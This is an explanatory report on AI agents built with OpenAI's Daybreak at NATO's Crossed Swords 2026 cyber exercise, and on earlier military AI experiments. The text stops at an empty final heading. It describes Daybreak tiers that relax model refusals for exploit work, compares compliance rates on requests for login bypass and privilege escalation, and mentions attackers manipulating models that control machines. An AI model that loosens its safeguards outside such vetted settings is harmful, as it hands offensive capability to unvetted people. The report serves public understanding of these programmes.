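# AI Agents in NATO's Crossed Swords 2026 Cyber Exercise

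## Which exercise was it, and who took part?

Crossed Swords is a yearly exercise in Tallinn, Estonia, in which military and civilian specialists practise attacking and defending computer systems. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in the same city, organises it. The 2026 edition ran from 2 to 6 November and brought together more than 250 people from over 40 countries. As a new part of the exercise, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations. They used Daybreak, a programme run by the American company OpenAI that gives vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity models. OpenAI publicised the work on 17 November, and the news site Defense One reported it the same evening, Washington time.

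### Agents, ranges and cyber operations

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent given an instruction runs a program, uses the output to choose its next step, and continues until it finishes or somebody stops it. In security work, its tools may include a code search, a store of network logs or a command line. Some of its steps therefore change things on a machine, and a wrong one can do damage before anybody notices.

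A cyber range removes most of that danger because it is a closed network of simulated systems, where people can practise attack and defence without touching real ones. Engineers can set it up to imitate an office network, a power grid or a railway, and restore everything after an attack. Tallinn has one called Cyber Range 14 (CR14), which the defence publisher Janes describes as the only cyber centre with NATO accreditation up to the level of NATO Secret. At a training event there in May 2026, members of the Estonian Defence Forces tried to break into simulated power and rail networks, while American soldiers searched the same networks for them.

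A defensive cyber operation protects one's own systems, or finds and removes an intruder. An offensive cyber operation enters or disrupts an opponent's systems, which in an exercise exist only for that purpose. Organisers usually call the attackers the red team and the defenders the blue team. The skills overlap considerably, because testing whether a network is secure takes a competent attacker, and defenders are better at hunting intruders when they know how intruders work. Crossed Swords trains people for both kinds of operation, unlike the two larger exercises it is most likely to be confused with.

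### Why it was not Cyber Coalition

*OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026), published in Defense One, says in one line that "NATO operators" built and deployed AI agents in an exercise that month with OpenAI's help. The line does not name the exercise. A reader who knows NATO's calendar might first think of Cyber Coalition, which NATO itself runs and which also takes place in Estonia towards the end of the year.

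The dates rule out Cyber Coalition. The 2026 exercise ran from 27 November to 4 December, according to Nikolaev (2026), *НАТО провела крупнейшие в своей истории киберучения* ("NATO has held the largest cyber exercise in its history"), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti that relays a statement from NATO's press service. It began nine days after Tucker's story was published. The 2025 exercise ended on 4 December 2025, so "this month" cannot refer to that one either.

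The exercise's name, Crossed Swords, comes from two articles about OpenAI's post, both from 17 November. Zorz (2026) wrote in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, for the trade site Help Net Security, that participants at the exercise had built and tested AI agents in Daybreak. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026) adds the place and the dates, 2 to 6 November. Both articles name the CCDCOE as the organiser.

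Cyber Coalition also differs from Crossed Swords in its leadership and focus. NATO's Military Committee governs it, and Allied Command Transformation, one of the alliance's two top-level commands, leads it. Participants practise defending military networks and the infrastructure a country depends on. Of the more than 1,300 people who took part in 2025, Janes counted about 200 in Tallinn, and the rest joined from elsewhere. Participants that year came from 29 NATO countries, seven partners (Austria, Georgia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Ukraine), the European Union, industry and universities.

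The number of participants in 2026 is less certain. The Ukrainian agency UNN, in *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026) ("NATO has held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance's history in Estonia"), reports more than 1,800, citing the Financial Times. Nikolaev reports about 1,300 from 29 member countries, citing NATO's press service. The press service should be the better source, but Nikolaev's figures are the same as those for 2025, and an exercise with the same attendance as the year before is unlikely to be the largest in the alliance's history. Either the press service counted a narrower group or someone reused the 2025 figures. The higher figure fits the claim of a record better, but it is also second-hand. By either figure, Cyber Coalition is at least five times the size of Crossed Swords.

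### The CCDCOE, the NCIA and the "NATO operators"

NATO has accredited the CCDCOE, but the centre is outside NATO's command structure, and its member nations fund and staff it. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Exercise Crossed Swords Tests Allied Cyber Operations* (2023) describes it as the largest of the alliance's Centres of Excellence, with every NATO country as a sponsor and contributions from eight partner nations; Japan, Ireland and Ukraine had recently joined. A commander at NATO's headquarters cannot order the centre to adopt a tool, and NATO is not committed to buying a tool because the centre chose it for an exercise.

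The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), by contrast, is an agency of the alliance that runs and protects NATO's own networks. It has a separate arrangement with OpenAI. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, OpenAI's post of 17 November, describes the company's work with the NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models. The post's most widely repeated number, up to 300 billion tokens a month, refers to this arrangement. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which a model's input and output are counted. The figure measures NATO's regular use of the models, not use by the 250 people in Tallinn over five days.

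The mistake is easy to make because the coverage reported the two stories together. Tucker's headline is about NATO's access to OpenAI's models, which concerns the NCIA, but the summary line below it is about the CCDCOE's exercise. Zorz separates them, putting the NCIA's access at the top of the article and the exercise further down, in a list of other European users that includes Ukraine's digital ministry and the French cyber agency.

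In practice the two bodies do work together. In April 2026 a team of NATO cyber experts joined Norway and Iceland in Locked Shields, the CCDCOE's large defensive exercise, and worked from the Norwegian Cyber Command in Lillehammer. The NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) presents the event as one that another organisation runs and NATO's people attend. The two bodies also worked together in Crossed Swords in 2025, a year before the agents were introduced. Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025) lists the NATO Cyber Operations Centre, which is part of the command structure, and the NATO Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the NCIA, among the bodies leading a headquarters in that edition.

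"NATO operators" is therefore only partly accurate. People who work for NATO itself have played in Crossed Swords, and may have done so again in 2026. But the participants came from more than 40 countries and NATO has 32 members, so at least nine of the countries were outside the alliance. The 2025 edition also included private companies. A person who built an agent in Tallinn could have been an officer in an allied cyber command, a specialist from a partner country or, if companies were included again, a company employee. Zorz uses the safer word "participants", as does Fox and Lion.

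Neither source gives the number of participants who worked with agents. It may have been a small group or most of the 250, so the total attendance doesn't show how large the AI work was.

### How Crossed Swords grew

Crossed Swords began as training for the red team that has to challenge thousands of defenders in Locked Shields. Cowan (2019), in *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise*, explains that the CCDCOE ran Crossed Swords before Locked Shields each year to train the specialists who would form that team. They included penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before somebody else does.

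Locked Shields dates from 2010 and is normally held every year. In 2026 it drew more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, according to NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). It is a "live-fire" exercise, meaning that the teams must keep their networks running while a red team attacks them in real time. Crossed Swords is about a sixteenth of the size but draws on almost as many countries, so its delegations must average about six people, compared with nearly a hundred at Locked Shields. The attackers in Crossed Swords are among those being trained, whereas in Locked Shields they are there to test the defenders.

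The early editions were small. The 2018 exercise, held in Latvia, had 80 participants from 15 countries. *AFCYBER teams with allied partners for XS19* (Biermann, 2019), a US Air Force account, describes the 2019 exercise as the third annual one, which would put the first in 2017. The CCDCOE and CERT.LV, Latvia's computer emergency response team, led the exercise jointly, and it moved between Estonia and Latvia.

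Even then the aims went beyond breaking into systems. According to C4ISRNET, an American trade publication, participants in 2018 had to work out who was behind an attack on their systems, launch a counterattack without giving themselves away, and coordinate with "kinetic" units, meaning forces that use physical means such as soldiers, vehicles and weapons. The organisers also wanted civilian operators of critical information systems to work alongside the military, an idea that returned on a larger scale seven years later.

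The 2019 edition ran from 28 January to 1 February and was the largest up to that point, with more than 100 people from 21 countries. Its organisers introduced unmanned ground vehicles and, in a more lasting change, a cyber command element. Until then the exercise had trained the people who carry out cyber operations. The command element added the staff officers who direct them, deciding which operation serves the wider plan, when it should happen and what must not go wrong. By 2025 that side of the exercise had grown into two full headquarters.

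| Edition | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 | 15 |
| 2019 | more than 100 | 21 |
| 2025 | about 240 | about 40 |
| 2026 | more than 250 | more than 40 |

Most of the growth in these figures came before 2026, and attendance that year was only slightly higher than the year before. When the 2026 exercise opened, Tõnis Saar, the CCDCOE's director, spoke of "growing demand for this kind of training". He may well be right, since demand for an exercise with limited places can grow even if attendance doesn't. The change between the two editions was in the work that some of the participants did.

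The 2025 edition, which opened on 4 November, is the best guide to how a modern Crossed Swords works. Major John William Dall directed it, with Peter Hladky as deputy. In their slides, *Exercise Crossed Swords*, Dall and Hladky (2025) define it as an exercise for both "operational-level" command staff, who manage offensive and defensive capabilities across a campaign, and "tactical-level" specialists, who carry out the individual operations. The exercise has to fit the work of both groups into "multi-domain operations", which combine action in cyberspace with action on land, at sea or in the air.

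The organisers set up two cyber headquarters for the command staff, each representing fictional nations in a simulated crisis. The Estonian Cyber Command led one, and the NATO Cyber Operations Centre and the NATO Cyber Security Centre led the other. Estonian World describes the operations as both defensive and "full-spectrum offensive". It says they also involved information operations, which try to influence what an opponent believes, legal advice, and cooperation with special operations forces, the small military units that carry out raids and reconnaissance. Legal advice matters because a headquarters that wants to disable a power station's control system, for example, has to ask who else depends on the electricity. The exercise lets commanders practise waiting for that answer before they have to do so in a war.

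In 2025, Saar argued that "we need to adopt a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities". The exercise had once trained attackers to give defenders opponents, but by then it trained attack as a military capability in its own right.

Civilian companies had a larger role than before. They and public bodies joined the military planning phase, and a new Critical Infrastructure Task Force brought together participants from the sectors that run essential services. mnemonic, a Norwegian security company that took part, says it helped decision-makers understand, plan and conduct cyber operations inside private infrastructure, and supported the response to attacks on private systems that could hamper the armed forces. The Maryland National Guard (2025), an American participant that trains regularly with Estonian units, attributes the drill's realism partly to immediate coordination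 with the owners of such infrastructure. The 2025 edition also included experiments with AI, before the agents took part in 2026.

### The 2026 edition

*NATO Conducted A Cyberattack Exercise Called "Crossed Swords"* (Mark, 2026) quotes the main paragraphs of the CCDCOE's statement announcing the start of the exercise's "execution phase". The rest of the blog post is a poor source, because it hints at a link between the exercise and a series of computer outages that began on 12 November, and its only evidence is that the dates are close. The quotation, however, agrees with what others published at the time. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026), a newsletter article from the second day of the exercise, gives the same dates, organiser, and figures of more than 250 participants and more than 40 countries.

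According to the CCDCOE's statement, participants came from NATO and non-NATO states to train in cyber operations and in coordinating them with kinetic activities. The statement described the trainees in nearly the same words as the year before, as command staff who manage offensive and defensive capabilities and specialists who work at the tactical level. In 2025 the organisers listed cooperation with special operations forces as a skill that the exercise developed, whereas in 2026 they described Crossed Swords as "integrated with a special operations forces exercise". This suggests that a second exercise ran alongside it, with its own troops and plan, and that the cyber teams had to fit its timetable. Saar called the integration a chance to prepare for cyber operations "in a multi-domain setting".

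The scenario is much harder to describe because the quoted paragraphs mention no fictional countries or headquarters and don't list the participating states. The two headquarters of 2025 may have returned, since the descriptions match closely, but exercise planners change their storylines from year to year. The range is also uncertain. Cyber Coalition 2025 used CR14 in Tallinn, but Crossed Swords 2026 may have used a different venue in the city.

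The quoted paragraphs also contain nothing about AI. That part of the exercise was nevertheless public almost at once.

### Who disclosed what, and when

The security news site SecurityWeek published Kovacs (2026), *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, on the morning of 3 November, the second day of the exercise. According to its summary line, the CCDCOE was integrating AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak into "offensive cyber operations training". OpenAI published its own post two weeks later.

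| Date in 2026 | Who | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the exercise, 2 November | CCDCOE | Dates, attendance, the two groups of trainees, the link to a special operations exercise |
| 3 November | Kovacs | AI agents and Daybreak as part of offensive training |
| 3 November | Teige | A test of how AI changes cyber operations, and of the human decisions that keep them under control |
| 17 November | OpenAI | The company's work with NATO and allied agencies, including the NCIA's access and the token figure |
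| 17 November | Zorz; Fox and Lion | Reports on OpenAI's post, with agents at Crossed Swords and an emphasis on human oversight |
| 18 November, 00:39 UTC | Tucker | "NATO operators" building and deploying agents in an exercise |
| 19 November | Mark | The CCDCOE's opening statement, in quotation |

Zorz and Fox and Lion were both writing up OpenAI's post on the day it appeared, so their agreement about the agents does not independently confirm the company's account. Kovacs's line dates from 3 November, when the exercise opened and before OpenAI's post, so it must be based on another source, most likely material from the CCDCOE. It is therefore better evidence that the AI work was part of the organisers' plan and not only a supplier's later description. It cannot show how the work turned out, because the participants still had most of the week ahead of them.

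The two disclosures also describe the exercise differently. Kovacs's summary describes the agents as part of training for attack. OpenAI presented its work with NATO under a title about strengthening cyber defences, and described Daybreak as a way to give "trusted defenders" advanced AI for authorised work such as reviewing software and testing fixes. Crossed Swords trains both attack and defence, so the two descriptions can both be true of the same week in Tallinn, but someone who read only OpenAI's would have had little reason to suspect that the exercise included attack.

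## What had military cyber exercises tried with AI before?

The organisers of Crossed Swords ran their own AI experiment in 2025, a year before they brought in Daybreak. In their slides, the exercise's directors, Dall and Hladky, give its objective as "initial experimentation" and describe a system that a competent hobbyist could have built. Its main documented use was to help staff officers plan. Researchers had already spent several years testing more active kinds of AI in other military exercises, so claims about what was new in 2026 need care.

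### Planning with and without AI at Crossed Swords 2025

The organisers ran the models on their own server, which had limited computing power. They used the openly available programs Ollama, which runs language models on a local machine, and Open WebUI, which gives users a chat page in their browser. The models came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for download. Dall and Hladky don't name the models, but a modest server can run only fairly small ones at a useful speed, so these were probably well behind the best commercial systems of the time.

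The exercise material was unclassified, so secrecy did not force the organisers to keep everything in-house, though it often would in real operations. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the CCDCOE's conference on cyber conflict, mentions a log-analysis tool that runs on Ollama so that its users don't have to send potentially sensitive security logs to an outside company.

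The organisers gave the system the documents a planning staff would have. Some covered the exercise's scenario, its starting conditions and its fictional nations, which were described in "country books". Others were real NATO documents, including the first four phases of the Comprehensive Operational Planning Directive, which sets out how a headquarters turns a political task into a plan. Those phases run from the first signs of a crisis to a written plan. The organisers also included the alliance's doctrine for cyberspace operations and standard templates for describing a country's politics, economy, infrastructure and people.

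The model drew on these papers through retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages and stores each one as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. When a planner asks about a fictional country's ports, for example, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the question before the model answers. Without this step, a downloaded model's answers would be guesses, because its training data did not include the files on the invented country.

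The training audience planned first without AI and then with it. Dall and Hladky report that the AI produced in seconds results that would have taken several hours to compile, and that planners could question the material as often as they liked. But planners had to know the field, the documents and the procedures to ask useful questions, and they needed expertise to judge whether an answer was correct and what it had left out, so the tool was most useful to people who could have done the work without it. The directors wrote that expert knowledge was gradually passing to AI agents, and that asking the right questions and analysing the output critically would become key skills.

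They also saw a chance to automate parts of the process and so speed up the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the military's term for the cycle of taking in a situation and responding to it. People would still make the decisions, with the AI supporting them.

The claim about speed is believable, because a language model can pull a table of facts out of long documents much faster than a person can. The experiment can't show whether the AI improved the plans, because the same people planned twice, in a fixed order. By the time they used the AI, they had already read the scenario and argued over the problem, and that alone would have led to some improvement. If half of the planners had started with the AI, the organisers could at least have compared the two groups' first attempts. Dall and Hladky also give no scores for the plans and no measurements of how long the planners took. "Would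 have taken" sounds like an experienced planner's estimate, and the seconds don't include the time an expert then spends checking. These gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the experiment, though they aren't a serious criticism of a first trial on a small server.

In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen (2026) collected scores for AI agents on a similar task. They gave the agents the scenario and orders that the 17 defending teams had received at Locked Shields 2025, and compared the resulting plans with what the teams reported afterwards. Three experts who had led national teams in the exercise then marked the AI's plans. The researchers tested five increasingly complex versions of the agents, each with three models. The best version combined retrieval with hand-picked background material, and its plan scored 7 out of 10. The researchers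 judged this good enough to speed up a human planner but not to replace one.

Anyone using a system like the one in Tallinn can learn from the agents' errors. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the best version got full marks for choosing what to defend first. The other versions, including the one that used retrieval without the hand-picked material, invented some of the things to be defended or left some out. A fifth version revised the best plan with advice from a wargaming tool, but made it worse because it focused on technical details and no longer listed everything to be defended. The agents also proposed teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. Even the 7 is somewhat flattering, because the researchers ran each combination three times and kept the best answer, while a planner with a deadline may ask only once.

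AI may have been used for more than planning at Crossed Swords in 2025. Dall and Hladky list both decision-making and "tactical operations" among the things AI was there to support. Hoover (2026), in *Maryland Guard Participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian Partners*, quotes an American squadron officer, Lieutenant Colonel Bob DeLuca, on the exercise's "tactical AI‑assisted execution". Hoover also reports that the Maryland airmen and their Estonian colleagues worked with "AI‑driven cyber tools" that were outside their usual experience. Neither account identifies the tools, so it is unclear whether they summarised logs for an analyst, for example, or took actions on the range. This makes it hard to judge how large a step the organisers took the following year.

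### A Canadian tool for analysts

In June 2025, five months before that edition of Crossed Swords, a Canadian team took an AI tool to the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX) in Poland, a three-week NATO event where countries test whether their systems work together. The tool was for "indications and warning", the intelligence work of spotting signs that something is about to happen. It used language models for analysis, translation and geolocation, and added the results to the wider picture that commanders use.

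Five part-time reservists from 33 Signals Regiment had built the tool in about six months, according to Daniel (2026), in *CAFCYBERCOM showcases new AI cyber tool at NATO exercise*. They were the only team in the cyber part of CWIX to use AI, which suggests such tools were still rare at NATO exercises in mid-2025. The organisers picked the project for an "Innovation Spotlight", and allied officers kept asking for demonstrations. This attention is better evidence of interest than of performance, because Daniel, a public affairs officer for the command that showed the tool, gives no accuracy figures.

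### Software that defended networks

The Canadian tool gave people information and left the next step to them. An experiment at Cyber Coalition in 2022 had already gone further by testing an autonomous cyberdefense agent. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2022) listed the use of AI to help counter cyber threats among that year's experiments, and *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes the test.

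Each of the six teams had a network, a simulated micro-grid (a small local electricity system) that supported it, and a list of objectives that included monitoring the grid and stopping the other teams from achieving theirs. The researchers gave a prototype defence agent to three randomly chosen teams, then looked at how long the systems stayed up and what the teams said about the experience. Random assignment made this a better design than the one at Crossed Swords three years later, because no team had to do the same job twice. But with only three teams in each group, one unusually good team could have decided the result, and the teams knew whether they had the agent when they gave their opinions. The researchers identified several things to improve, including the prototype's automated responses and the way it worked with its human operators.

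The prototype was an agent in an older sense of the word, software that watched a network and could respond by itself. It was almost certainly not built around a language model, as the agents of 2026 were, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at about the time of the exercise. Bernd Hansen, who headed the cyberspace branch at Allied Command Transformation, told Davies in *AI cyber attacks are a 'critical threat'* that the year's AI experiment was "a two-way street". Participants had to recognise AI that their opponents were using and also explore its use in their own operations.

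Another group of researchers, some of them at the CCDCOE, has been working towards a defending team for Locked Shields that would need no people. Dijk and colleagues describe the plan, which dates from 2021. Sensors would collect network traffic, event logs and users' requests for help in a shared database. An AI component would look for signs of an attack and add its findings to the database. A separate control component would decide whether to act, for example by changing a firewall rule or restarting a machine. The researchers did not foresee in their original plan how good language models would become. By 2025 they expected the models to help at nearly every stage, from finding weaknesses before the attack to writing the reports afterwards. They also warned that an attacker might manipulate a model that controls machines into issuing harmful commands.

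Some of this had reached a live exercise by March 2026. Pihelgas, one of the paper's co-authors, describes joining an AI research team at the Partners' Run, the final rehearsal for Locked Shields, in which 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks. The research team included people from the CCDCOE, the Netherlands Defence Academy and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, and used the rehearsal to explore what AI agents could do for defenders. Pihelgas mostly names tasks a junior analyst would do, such as sorting alerts, adding context to them and picking out the incidents most likely to take a service down. In one experiment, several machines had the same weakness, and each agent found it separately and at a slightly different time because the agents did not share what they knew. He concludes that the next step is several specialised agents that exchange information.

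### What the CCDCOE said after Locked Shields 2026

The main exercise followed in April. AI had been part of the 2025 edition's story, and NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) listed "AI-driven narratives" among the new features. A year later, NATO CCDCOE credited companies and universities with helping to integrate AI "across key components of the exercise", but did not name the components.

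Afterwards, the centre's representatives spoke about AI in much stronger terms. In *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026), a CCDCOE representative named language models as the exercise's most novel cyber lesson. The representative described a period of "minimal restrictions and guardrails" on the models and called them a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders that had not existed in that form even a year earlier. Saar, the centre's director, made the same point more mildly in a closing statement quoted by the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. He said the next task was to train on the lessons of the exercise, especially since AI was still changing both attack and defence.

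These judgements deserve some weight because they come from people who had just watched thousands of attacks on 16 teams, but they were not backed by a comparison between teams that used AI heavily and teams that didn't. The most specific public claims come from an advertisement by a supplier, Alias Robotics. *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) describes semi-autonomous defence software that supported more than 60 analysts at once during the exercise, always under human oversight. The performance figures are the company's own, but the document suggests that at least one team was using AI for more than answering questions.

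### The US Army's tabletop exercise

On 27 April 2026, three days after Locked Shields ended, the US Army held an AI exercise at the Pentagon. It brought in 14 senior executives from technology and security companies for half a day, including one each from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Unlike Locked Shields, this was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined crisis without attacking or defending a network.

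The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the scenario as a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an adversary was using AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapting faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to suggest existing products that could help and deal with the networks' mixture of old and new equipment, a problem common to large organisations. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to consider, none of which was a specific product.

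Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that officials told reporters the purpose was to secure the Army's own networks, not to plan attacks. Besides assistants for analysts, the group discussed luring and manipulating an enemy's AI agents, and which processes the Army could eventually automate completely. "It's not just about augmenting the human," Eubank said. The Army planned to test promising tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days before buying them through its normal procedures.

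OpenAI was therefore discussing defensive agents with a NATO member's army six months before Crossed Swords. No public evidence shows that one event led to the other, and the work in Tallinn went beyond defence.

### What participants did differently in 2026

Before participants at Crossed Swords began to build agents in 2026, AI in these exercises mostly answered questions or supported analysts, as the 2025 planning assistant and the Canadian tool did. There were earlier exceptions. The prototype at Cyber Coalition could respond to attacks four years earlier, and researchers ran agents in the Locked Shields rehearsal eight months before Crossed Swords. Canadian reservists had also made their own AI tool for a NATO exercise in 2025, before the soldiers in Tallinn did.

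At Crossed Swords 2026, participants built AI agents as part of the exercise and then had to deploy them. Earlier, the teams at Cyber Coalition had received an agent that somebody else had made, and the agents at the Locked Shields rehearsal had been a research team's project. The Canadians had spent six months on their tool before taking it to Poland.

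## What did OpenAI supply, and does offensive training fit its terms?

Participants in Tallinn had five days to work with Daybreak, a commercial OpenAI product. Daybreak is mainly a system of permissions that OpenAI uses to decide who may use its models for security work, which models they get, and how readily those models help with tasks that might also be useful to criminals.

OpenAI needs such a system because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A thief might request an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, but so might an engineer checking that the flaw has been fixed. OpenAI trains its ordinary models to refuse many of these requests and uses separate filters to block others. Both measures also hinder legitimate work, so the company relaxes them for customers it has vetted.

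### Daybreak's tools and tiers

eWeek's *OpenAI's Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities* dates the launch to 11 May 2026 and gives the purpose as finding, checking and fixing software flaws earlier in development. There were three levels of access at the start, according to The Hacker News (2026). Customers could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, the same model under "Trusted Access for Cyber" for verified defensive work, or GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for red teaming and penetration testing. Daybreak therefore covered attack techniques from its first day, almost six months before Crossed Swords.

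Customers also get Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Codex Security, an add-on that searches code for flaws an attacker could reach, gathers evidence and drafts a repair for a person to review. OpenAI's post *Daybreak* (22 June 2026) reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. It argued that defenders now had more flaws than they could deal with, and that repairing them had become the hard part.

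The present two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August. On its help page for the programme, OpenAI sets out what each one adds to ordinary use:

| Access | Models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with normal safeguards | Code review, repairs, planning against likely threats |
| Daybreak Blue | Some general models, with fewer refusals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, ranking flaws by urgency, testing fixes |
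| Daybreak Red | Specialised cyber models, and more general models with fewer refusals | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing and testing exploits |

Red access gives anyone practising attacks far more help than Blue access does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often the company's models comply with requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. The exact percentages depend on which requests OpenAI chose, but a fair amount of rewording would not remove a difference this large. The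 test measures willingness more than skill. On OpenAI's other tests, the two GPT-5.6 models scored closer together, and each beat the other on some.

To join, an organisation tells OpenAI about its security capabilities, its planned work and the account it will use. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the purpose and whether access would strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, prove their identity, pay for a subscription and log in with a physical security key. Red is for organisations, which need a separate approval and stronger verification. After approval, an administrator must still enable the extra permissions.

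OpenAI also allows customers to use Daybreak only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A closed range meets that condition.

### Whose access was it, and to which model?

The reports on OpenAI's post don't name the model that participants used in Tallinn. Zorz and Fox and Lion mention only Daybreak, as does EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026). If participants built agents for attack, as Kovacs suggests, Red is a better guess than Blue, which would have been frustrating to work with. Blue would have worked well for agents that only sorted alerts or reviewed code. Even Red access wouldn't identify the model, because every organisation with it can use GPT-5.6-Cyber and several general models with fewer refusals, including GPT-6 Astra.

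Two later products are easier to rule out. OpenAI announced its newest specialised model on 5 November, the fourth day of the exercise. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as finding and validating exploitable flaws within limits researchers set, which would have suited a training event. But customers need another approval beyond Red to use it, and participants would have had only a day and a half left to rebuild their agents. They could have had early access, but OpenAI would have had good reason to mention it.

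The other product, Daybreak Red Team, is separate from the Daybreak Red tier. OpenAI presented it on 12 November, six days after the exercise ended, together with Daybreak Defense Factory, which prepares repairs for developers to examine. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) describes how Red Team tests a web application with several agents. One coordinates, others study the code and check whether a suspected flaw is exploitable, and reviewing agents go over the results. OpenAI was offering Red Team only to selected customers, with a waiting list. People in Tallinn built their own version of what OpenAI was about to sell ready-made.

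It is unclear whose OpenAI accounts the participants used. OpenAI doesn't let a Daybreak customer share its access with outside users, and most of the people at Crossed Swords don't work for the CCDCOE. OpenAI may have counted everyone at the exercise as the centre's own users, delegations may have brought accounts from home, or the company may have made a special arrangement. Knowing which would show how closely anyone vetted the individual users. Tucker describes OpenAI's part only as "help", and EconoTimes says that the company "supported" the exercise. Either word could mean anything from providing logins to sending a team of engineers.

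### NATO's own access and the 300 billion tokens

The 300 billion tokens are part of the NCIA's continuing access, which is separate from OpenAI's support for the exercise. It is unclear whether one contract covers both. The NCIA arrangement may also be fairly new. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (8 July 2026) lists eight countries and the EU's institutions as partners for trusted access to its cyber tools, and mentions a separate partnership with Britain. It does not list NATO, so NATO's access either began later or was not yet public.

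OpenAI puts NATO's use at "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month", or up to 10 billion a day. A token of English is typically about three-quarters of a word, so this would be up to 7.5 billion words a day. Reading them all would take about 62,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. The true number of words is probably lower, because program code and network logs break into more tokens per word than ordinary prose does.

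Most of that text is likely to be repetition. A language model keeps no memory between steps, so the software around an agent usually resends the whole history at each step, including the instructions, the files, and all the commands and results so far. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 more. The model takes in 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second, and 118,000 at the fiftieth. Over the fifty steps it takes in 3.45 million tokens, almost 29 times the 120,000 tokens of distinct text in the history.

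At that rate, 300 billion tokens would cover roughly 87,000 such tasks a month, or 2,900 a day. That is still heavy use for an organisation, but less extreme than the token total suggests. The ratio is higher for agents that work for hours and lower when software shortens the history as it goes. OpenAI's word "raw" suggests that it counted repeated text in full, including text that suppliers often store and charge for at a lower rate.

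"Up to" also makes the figure a maximum. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI didn't specify the period it covers, so it could describe one unusual month, perhaps when the NCIA scanned a large amount of old code. OpenAI also doesn't separate input from output tokens or say how many people or programs used them. The figure is a poor measure of how much NATO benefits from the models, since a badly designed agent that keeps repeating steps uses more tokens than a good one.

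### Two views of training for attack

If an agent at Crossed Swords breaks into a simulated power company, the break-in can be seen as ordinary security testing, the kind that banks and hospitals pay for every year. The organisers built the machines and invited the attack, and nobody loses electricity. The people watching learn what an intrusion looks like from the inside, which will help them recognise one back home. Some of them may later attack the defenders at Locked Shields, who will then be better prepared for a real opponent.

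OpenAI's public case for Daybreak fits this view well. Fox and Lion quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, saying in the company's post that the programme gives defenders better tools "to help them find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them". Defenders who never practise attack will find fewer of those vulnerabilities.

The other view is that military attackers differ from penetration testers in what they do after a break-in. A tester reports the flaw so that the owner can repair it, while a military attacker keeps it secret and uses it when a commander wants to cut the power. Crossed Swords also trains people for the military role, since its command staff practise managing offensive capabilities and its 2026 edition was tied to a special operations exercise. A second summary of Kovacs's article, written for social media, places Daybreak in "joint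 cyber and kinetic operations training". Saar, the CCDCOE's director, had called for strong offensive capabilities a year earlier. On this view, the exercise hurts nobody but still prepares people for real attacks, as rifle practice does.

The first view is right that everyone at a well-run range acts with permission, and the skills do carry over to defence. But permission to attack a simulated power company doesn't determine what the training is for. The second view has better evidence on that point, because the organisers describe offensive operations as something the exercise teaches. The exercise would therefore have broken OpenAI's rules only if they included a rule about purpose, and OpenAI has published several sets of rules that could contain one.

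### OpenAI's usage policy

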